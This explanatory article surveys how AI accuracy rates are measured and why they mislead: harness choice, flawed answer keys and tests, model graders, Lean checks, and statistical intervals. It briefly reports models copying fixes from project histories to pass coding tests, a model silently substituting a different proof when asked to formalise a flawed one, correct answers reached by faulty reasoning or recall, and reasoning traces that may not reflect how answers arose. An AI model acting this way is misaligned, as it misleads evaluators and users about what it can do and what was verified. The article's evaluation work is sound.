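# Measuring how often AI reasoning reaches correct conclusions

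## What a rate of correct conclusions is

An artificial intelligence system's *rate of correct conclusions* is the share of its final answers, over a stated set of tasks, that are correct. Its *error rate* is one minus that share. A system with 90 right answers out of 100 has a rate of correct conclusions of 90% and an error rate of 10%. Developers publish figures of this kind with new models, and other people use them to judge how far to trust the next answer. The rate is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the same model can have very different rates depending on who tests it and how.

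### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers produce one by running enormous amounts of text through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them (the model's *weights*) to reduce its prediction errors. To answer a question, the software picks a word or fragment at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Engineers call this *sampling*.

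Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI, calls this text a *chain of thought*, also known as a *reasoning trace*. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long trace before its final answer. The survey illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube", then explained how a sugar cube fitted each line. A reasoning model went through the clues first, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee beans.

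Because of the random picks, a second run on the same question can follow a different trace to a different answer. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), a paper on combining several answers to one question, reports 16 runs over the same 1,000 questions under one fixed procedure. All 16 answers agreed on only 457 of them. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always takes the most probable fragment. But when Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each of their tests 30 times in *ReasonBENCH*, scores at temperature zero varied about as much as at 0.7, and in some cases more. They note that commercial providers seldom guarantee that the same request will run the same way twice. A published score is therefore an estimate of what a partly random process tends to produce.

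The score itself usually comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Take an invented example, with figures chosen to keep the sums easy. An assistant answers a benchmark of 200 questions, of which 120 are routine and 80 are hard:

| Questions | Asked | Right | Rate of correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Hard | 80 | 56 | 70% |
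| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |

Its rate of correct conclusions on this benchmark is 85%, and its error rate is 15%.

### Five details that a percentage leaves out

A claim such as "it is right 90% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies the system, the tasks, what counts as correct, the conditions, and the number of attempts.

The system comes first because a model's name does not identify it. People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. In September 2026, results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the surrounding software can matter. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. On the day OpenAI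 launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit foundation behind the benchmark published two headline scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which come from the same model on the same private set of games. The two runs used different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can call and what text carries over from one request to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and keeps only the notes in the model's visible output from move to move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to also keep the hidden reasoning between moves, and to condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

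The headline comparison is slightly uneven because the 62.7% came from the highest reasoning-effort setting and the 99.9% from a lower one. At the highest setting, the Provider Adapter harness scored 98.6% and the other harness 62.7%. ARC Prize runs each test once, so neither score comes with a measure of chance variation. Chance is still a poor explanation for the gap, because the Provider Adapter harness led by at least 35 points at all six effort settings.

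Which of the two is Astra's real score? ARC Prize treats them as answers to different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Trouble starts when someone mixes them. Much of the launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. (TNW, a technology news site, had printed the mismatched pair in its own launch story.)

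Other tests had similar results. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, though ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an improvement too. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) states that the model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points out of 42 on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in its developer's own software, and 32.0 in AutoFyn, the harness that the report presents. The test is small, and here too the people reporting the gain built the software, but the model was the same in both runs.

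*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the score as a measure of efficiency, so none of the ARC-AGI-3 figures is strictly a rate of correct conclusions. For each level that a system completes, the scorer divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took and squares the result. A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the total is the average over all games. A system could finish every level of every game and still score about 62.7% if it took about 26% more actions than the baseline on each level. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show what share of the games a system solved.

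The rate of correct conclusions depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of system. The invented assistant's 85% applies to a mix of three routine questions to every two hard ones. A user who asks only hard questions should expect a rate nearer 70%. It is not always obvious which questions will be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that systems do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the expected share of correct answers on the exact questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected share across the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. Users nearly always want to know the generalized accuracy but see a benchmark score instead.

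A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, also has to decide what counts as correct. Grading a numerical answer is mostly comparison, but grading a written proof takes judgment, and judgments differ. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how to grade university-level proofs, reports 67.7% for the consensus of human experts, and 72.2% and 90.2% for two language models acting as graders. A developer who relied on the more lenient model would report much better mathematical performance than the experts found.

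Conditions cover whatever the tester can vary while the system stays the same, including how much reasoning it may do, which tools it may use, and when the test cuts it off. Astra's score under the Standard harness ran from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 35.2% with the effort set to none, so more reasoning did not always mean a higher score. ARC Prize gives models no tools by default and rules out web search because a search could leak the questions. That is sensible for a test, but a customer whose assistant searches the web is using it under different conditions.

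Allowing more attempts can nearly double a score. *ISA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of low-level programming tasks, allows up to five attempts at each task. In one group of 36 tasks, the model Gemma-4 31B solved an average of 17.7 (49%) on the first attempt and 32.0 (89%) within five. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded.

"Attempts" can also mean repetitions of the whole test, which show how much of a score is luck. Scores often vary little between repetitions. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centred models, ran every benchmark three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmarks tended to be the small ones. However, a steady average can hide many changes in individual results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (systems that write and run programs over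 many steps), reports five runs of one configuration. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale of 100, but of 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Rankings can also change between runs when systems score close together. In one comparison by Potatmitis and colleagues, the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a single run of each would have put them in the wrong order fairly often.

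A complete statement about the invented assistant might be that this version, with web search off, answered 200 exam questions once each, three fifths of them routine, and matched the answer key on 170. Few published figures come with that much detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

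### What the rate leaves open about a single answer

Suppose the assistant concludes that a certain bridge design will hold. An engineer might ask whether the design will hold, whether the reasoning in the trace is sound (it starts from true premises and each step follows), or how often conclusions that the assistant reaches in this way are true. A rate of correct conclusions bears directly on only the last question, though it is easy to misread as a judgment of this particular design or argument.

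A rate of correct conclusions doesn't show which answers are wrong. Thirty of the assistant's 200 answers are wrong, and the rate would be 85% whichever thirty they were. Some systems attach a probability to each answer to help identify the wrong ones, but those probabilities need to be tested separately.

A rate of correct conclusions is also weak evidence about the reasoning, because a bad argument can produce a right answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails on almost any other fraction. The example comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts such cases into six types. In the type called miracle steps, the derivation makes no progress and then the correct result appears without justification. They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions,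 chosen because a smaller model had only ever answered them correctly through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, did so in 12 of its 25. The results show that strong models could get the right answer for bad reasons, but the way the questions were chosen means these shares don't indicate how often this happens on ordinary questions, and newer models have since replaced both.

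Even someone who only wants right answers may have reason to care about faulty reasoning if the questions change. Mang and colleagues made the smaller model answer without any working and looked at its top 64 candidate answers. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. The share was 83% for problems where they had seen miracle steps and 63% for those with other kinds of faulty reasoning. They think memorized answers probably explain part of this, since there were too many possible answers for guessing to do so well. If they are right, some of a model's score reflects recall, which doesn't help with a question whose answer was never in the training text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a related gap, with models doing very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was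 correct and much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

Checking the argument itself is therefore better when someone can do it. Some arguments are too long to check. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests that OpenAI examined, the record of a single game could exceed 175,000 characters. Others are partly hidden, as in Astra's 99.9% run, where ARC Prize could not read the model's reasoning. Others are too difficult for the people checking them. Mang and colleagues dropped four problems from their analysis because their annotators either lacked the mathematics or were unsure that they understood the solution, even though the problems came from school-competition and similar benchmarks rather than from research.

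Someone who cannot follow an AI assistant's reasoning is much like a patient who cannot read an X-ray. The patient can still reasonably ask how often the radiologist's readings prove right, and reliabilism, a view in philosophy, holds that such a record is what justifies a belief. The record depends on past cases in which someone found out the truth another way, such as from a biopsy for the radiologist or an answer key for the assistant. A question that no human has solved has no answer key, so any rate someone quotes for it has to come from other questions.

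## Deciding which conclusions are correct

Answer keys contain mistakes, so a benchmark that uses one can still give a misleading rate of correct answers. Every other way of marking has the same weakness. A marker can accept a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*), which makes the system look more reliable than it is, or reject a right one (a *false rejection*), which makes it look less reliable. Which mistake is more common depends on whether the answers are marked by a key, software tests, a human expert, another model or a proof checker.

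### Answer keys

An answer key suits questions with one short answer. The research organisation Epoch AI uses one for FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems so hard that a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The score depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess earns the same point as a derivation. If the key is wrong, the model gets the point only by giving the same wrong answer.

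Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many still had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that a human review would follow. Epoch released the outcome on June 12. It corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores then rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts by the link aggregator Backlist. This would be expected if the old errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong.

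A flawed answer key also limits how low a measured error rate can go. Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will have a measured error rate of 10%. A system that is right 90% of the time will score about 81%, so its error rate will look nearly twice as high as it is. The problem gets worse as models improve, because most of a weak system's measured errors are real. A score above 90% would be a bad sign, since a system can only reach it by reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

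### Test suites

A programming task has many correct solutions, so testers usually run the submitted code against automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, writes a change, and passes if the changed code passes tests that the model never receives. Those tests come from the project's own fix, and developers wrote them to check that fix rather than every possible one.

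OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the tasks. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks materially flawed:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a detail that the description never mentioned. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.
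- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests check the fixes for three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

This was a second round of checking, since three experts had already reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of the 82 without memorized information, the highest possible score without it would be about 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that wasn't in the description, and the model recalled in its reasoning trace that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI probed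 could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The score alone therefore can't show how much bad tests lowered it or memorized answers raised it.

OpenAI's choice of the 138 tasks affected which faulty tests the audit could find. Tests that reject correct code show up among the tasks that models keep failing, but OpenAI left out most of the tasks that models pass, where tests that accept incorrect code show up.

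OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post reporting an audit of the full set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

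This time the reviewers did find false acceptances. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. Even by the lower count, 200 tasks are broken, so it must have passed at least 56 of them. Lax tests probably explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others, since the tests also accept copied fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

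### Human experts and model graders

Someone has to read proofs and long written answers to grade them. Human experts are the usual standard, but they disagree with each other fairly often. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90.4% agreement between graders in mathematics competitions where they only pass or fail a solution. If two graders disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct grade than it looks, since both graders can miss the same gap in a long and fluent argument, or fail a correct proof because it is badly written.

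Experts are also slow and expensive, so many testers use models to grade. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested three cheap models on 1,000 competition proofs that humans had already graded. Each model received the proof, a correct reference proof and the marking scheme. The strictest rule accepted a proof only if all three models passed it. Humans had passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted under this rule, so it still let through about one bad proof for every six good ones. A majority vote accepted more proofs, including 91.2% of those that humans had passed.

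The results were similar or worse on research mathematics. For *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of lemmas from research papers, experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model grader had accepted. They confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs, depending on which model had written them. These figures are rough because there were only 10 to 20 proofs per model. They also leave out false rejections, because the experts saw only accepted proofs.

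Model graders seem to have particular trouble when the question is wrong. *QEDBENCH*, the study of university-level proofs, included a few statements that are false as written. In one task about networks, some models gave a counterexample, and *QEDBENCH* reports that the model graders deducted marks for it. One grader called the insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but still deducted a tenth of the marks. In an algebra task, human graders gave zero to every supposed proof of a false statement, while the model graders did not detect that the statement was false. This is worrying for open problems, where nobody knows in advance whether the statement is true.

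### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A tester who knows how often a grader rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones can correct the measured accuracy for those mistakes. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. To measure them, someone has to mark a sample of answers more carefully and compare those marks with the grader's.

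*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a model grader with human raters on answers from GPT-4o. The humans marked 72.0% of the answers correct. Of all the answers, the grader correctly accepted 61.2% and wrongly rejected 10.8%, so its sensitivity was 61.2/72.0, or 85.0%. The humans marked the other 28.0% wrong. The grader rejected 27.1% and accepted 0.9%, so its specificity was 27.1/28.0, or 96.8%. The grader was too strict overall, accepting 62.1% of the answers, about ten points below the human figure.

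The correction follows from adding up the two ways in which an answer can be accepted:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the legal figures, the formula correctly recovers 72.0% from the observed 62.1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

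If a grader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% accepts 40% of a model's answers, the true rate of correct answers is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 26.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader accepts about 253 of the 267 correct ones and 147 of the 733 wrong ones, so only about 63% of the 400 answers it accepts are correct.

How far someone can trust an accepted answer from this grader depends heavily on how many answers were right to begin with:

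| True rate | Right answers accepted (per 1,000) | Wrong answers accepted (per 1,000) | Observed rate | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 98% |
| 26.7% | 253 | 147 | 40% | 63% |
| 2% | 19 | 196 | 21.5% | 9% |

When nearly every answer is wrong, the grader has many chances to accept a wrong answer and few to accept a right one. A model that got everything wrong would still have an observed rate of 20%. In the bottom row, raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only one right answer. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the wrong acceptances from 196 to about 10, and about two thirds of the accepted answers would then be right. False acceptance is therefore the more serious grading error for difficult research problems, where right answers are probably rare.

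The formula gives an accurate rate only if the two numbers that go into it are accurate. In the example, the true rate would be 21.4% if the specificity were 75%, and 31.3% if it were 85%. A specificity measured on one model's wrong answers may also be too high for a stronger model, whose mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

### What a Lean check certifies

Formal verification is attractive because its specificity is close to perfect for the statement being checked. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in enough detail for a small core program, the kernel, to check each step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, describes the usual standard. A proof counts if the kernel accepts it, it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and it leaves no step blank. A bug in the kernel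 could in principle let a false proof through, but a more common problem is a correct proof of a Lean statement that doesn't match the intended one.

Contributors have fixed 291 statements in the collection that didn't match their intended meaning. In 48% of these, someone had misrepresented the original, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean defines things. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but in Lean a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, with zeros above the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition, and any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been trivially true.

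An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the original. Seven of these were still valid problems of similar or greater difficulty. Four were impossible to prove as written, so no system could score more than 96%. Three were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for proving one without proving the original.

Lean also cannot confirm a correct argument that nobody has managed to write in the required form. According to a passage quoted in a Lean community chat archive (2026), very little of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system has fewer known results to build on. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the same 100 statements without tools and 68% when it could use Lean's tools over several rounds, so many of its first failures were evidently fixable.

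OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, shows a different limit. A famous open problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement came from the public collection with only technical changes, so OpenAI is unlikely to have proved a conveniently altered problem. Scientific American reported that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness".

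That is reasonable for the theorem, but OpenAI had also published a 166-page paper with a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that the Lean proof is not a translation of the paper. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. The paper also bounds a term involving pressure using one quantity, while the Lean proof uses a different argument and gets a different bound that needs a second quantity. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean check can't show that the paper's proof is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

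In one small example, GPT-6 Astra received a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Systems of this kind revise the Lean code until the checker accepts it, without comparing the result with the original argument. A faulty proof can therefore appear to have been verified when the checker accepted a different proof.

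The mismatch probably doesn't undermine the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the written proof to be technically correct, though they found it very hard to read. A rate of correct conclusions depends on whether the conclusion being counted is that the theorem is true, which Lean strongly supports, or that the paper's proof is correct, which readers still need to check.

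Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can tell, for every mathematical text, whether it has a faithful translation. People can still check a particular paper, as Bastounis and colleagues did, but the amount of work makes this difficult in practice. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, using mainly other models to check that the translations were faithful. Its paper reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book. A Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

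### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Right answers that come from faulty reasoning, like the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found, matter little to someone whose questions resemble the test questions. A shortcut that works 85% of the time on one kind of question should work about as often on new questions of the same kind.

Whether a system solved the questions or remembered their answers matters when the questions change. Suppose that two systems each get 85 out of 100 benchmark questions right. The first can solve about 85% of questions at this level, whether or not it has seen them. The second saw 50 of the questions and their answers in training, gets all 50 right, and solves 35 of the other 50. On 100 new questions, the first should get about 85 right and the second about 70. GPT-5.2's success on the `edit_only` task was probably like the second system's.

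Systems can also rely on shortcuts without having seen the answers. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do well on a set of visual puzzles by using surface features, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Reading the trace may not reveal such shortcuts, because a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In one 2025 study of open models that Quanta Magazine describes, between 30% and 60% of the steps had almost no effect on the answer. In another, replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. The quality of a trace is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the method. Researchers on both sides of the debate accept that findings from smaller open models may not apply to the leading ones.

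How a system reaches an answer matters less when someone can check each answer separately. Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the puzzle study, gives the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes are useful even though they rely on statistical associations that nobody fully understands. But a user who asks for a proof is asking for the argument, so if the reasoning fails, the answer is wrong even when the theorem is true. A grader who checks only the last line will report too high a rate of correct answers.

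## From a test score to an error rate

Even with perfect marking, a score depends partly on luck. The invented assistant got 170 of its 200 questions right, but it might have got 165 on another 200 of the same kind, or 174 on a second run of the same ones. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval around the score. Its width should depend on which accuracy they want to estimate.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

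*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions.

Suppose the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 85%, because every run of the test produces the same 170 right answers. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because the 200 questions may be easier or harder than most questions of their kind. If the answers vary between runs, benchmark accuracy is uncertain too, and generalized accuracy is uncertain for both reasons. The same score therefore needs a wider interval when someone uses it to estimate generalized accuracy.

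Accuracy on the benchmark itself is occasionally what we want to measure. Wang (2025) gives two examples in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a driving test whose questions are public and a single important problem such as P versus NP, an open question in computer science. Most other uses require the wider interval.

The textbook 95% interval for a score *p* on *n* questions is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 80.1% to 89.9% for the assistant. A 95% method should produce an interval that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that the textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0 and the interval has no width, even though 20 questions can't prove that the system never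 fails.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's method asks which true rates would make the observed score unsurprising, and works out the expected scatter separately for each candidate rate. With *z* = 1.96, the result is

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

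For 20 out of 20, this gives 83.9% to 100%. For the assistant's 170 out of 200, the centre is 84.3% and the half-width is 4.9 points, so the interval runs from 79.4% to 89.3%. Its error rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 21%.

That interval applies to questions like the 200 on the test, three fifths of them routine, when the assistant answers each one once with web search off. It doesn't apply to hard questions alone. The assistant got 56 of the 80 hard questions right, which gives a Wilson interval of 59.2% to 78.9%, entirely below the interval for the full mix of questions.

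### Variation between questions and between runs

Each question has some probability that the system will answer it correctly on a given run. These probabilities vary from question to question, and unless a probability is 0 or 1, the result on that question also varies from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the two kinds of variation simply add up:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

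Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of runs on each. Benchmark accuracy involves only the within-question part, because the questions stay the same.

Two systems can have the same score and very different mixtures of the two. Suppose System A is always right on the same 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while System B has an 80% chance of being right on every question. If the runs are independent, they compare as follows:

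| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one run, on average | 80% | 80% |
| Right five times running | 80% | 33% |
| Right in at least three of five runs | 80% | 94% |
| Right at least once in five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy, 200 questions once each | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy, 200 questions ten times each | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

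The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. A single run can't distinguish the two systems. System A repeats its wrong answers, so asking it again doesn't help, whereas disagreement between System B's runs is a sign that an answer may be wrong. System B is far less useful than System A to someone who needs the same task done correctly five times in a row, but far more useful to someone who can take a majority vote. For reasons like these, researchers at Princeton compared 14 models on twelve reliability metrics.

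Real systems lie between the two. Miller works through a case where the probabilities of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Variation between runs then makes up two thirds of the variance of a single-run score. Running each question twice removes a third of the total variance, and four runs remove half. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

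Treating ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 independent results makes the standard error too small. For System A, it would be 0.9 points instead of the real 2.8. Miller recommends averaging the runs on each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is also a poor way to get a more precise score. In another of Miller's examples, a system answers true-or-false questions, again with its probabilities of answering correctly spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at the normal temperature already has a total variance of 1/4, so the tester gains nothing and can no longer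 reduce the variance with more runs. If the probabilities run from one third to 1 instead, the change also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the test no longer measures how the system performs at its normal temperature.

Wang measured both kinds of variation on real benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, he used 1,000 answers per question and found that, for the difference between two language models' scores, variation between runs was about twice as large as variation between questions. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out in that difference. It doesn't cancel out in an estimate of one system's error rate.

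Ordinary confidence intervals also leave out error from the tester's own choices, such as the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the model used as grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that because of this, the intervals miss the true value more often as the data grows. Extra questions narrow the interval without removing the error from, say, an unusual prompt. On a small benchmark, such effects are hard to separate from chance. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

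### A model of ability and difficulty

Averaging a system's scores ignores what other systems' answers show about the questions. A *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical model common in other fields, uses that information to estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together.

In its simplest form, the mixed model gives every system one number for ability and every question one number for difficulty. Subtracting the difficulty from the ability gives a number that can be anything from very negative to very positive. A *link function* connects this number to a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which leads to

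probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance. The effect of extra ability depends on the question:

| Difficulty of the question | System with ability 2 | System with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |

The mixed model treats each recorded answer as a toss of a coin weighted with this probability. It is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a population, usually with a normal distribution. The fitting software searches for the abilities, difficulties and spread of difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

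The evaluator gets the generalized accuracy by averaging the probability of a right answer over the whole distribution of difficulties. Using the average difficulty instead would give the wrong result. For example, if half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 3, a system with ability 2 will get 57.5% right on average, but the formula gives 62% at the average difficulty of 1.5.

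*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the idea to several levels, with questions grouped into subjects and subjects into broader domains. The estimate for a group with few results then also uses results from similar groups, which helps when each trial costs hundreds of dollars and there are fewer than 20 trials.

Their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that the evaluator still has to decide what the overall figure should represent. The system got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Counting every question equally gives about 78%, while the *HiBayES* estimate gives the two domains equal weight and is about 65%. Luettgau and colleagues consider the higher figure an overestimate, but it would be right for a user whose questions came in the same proportions as the test.

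### Checking the mixed model

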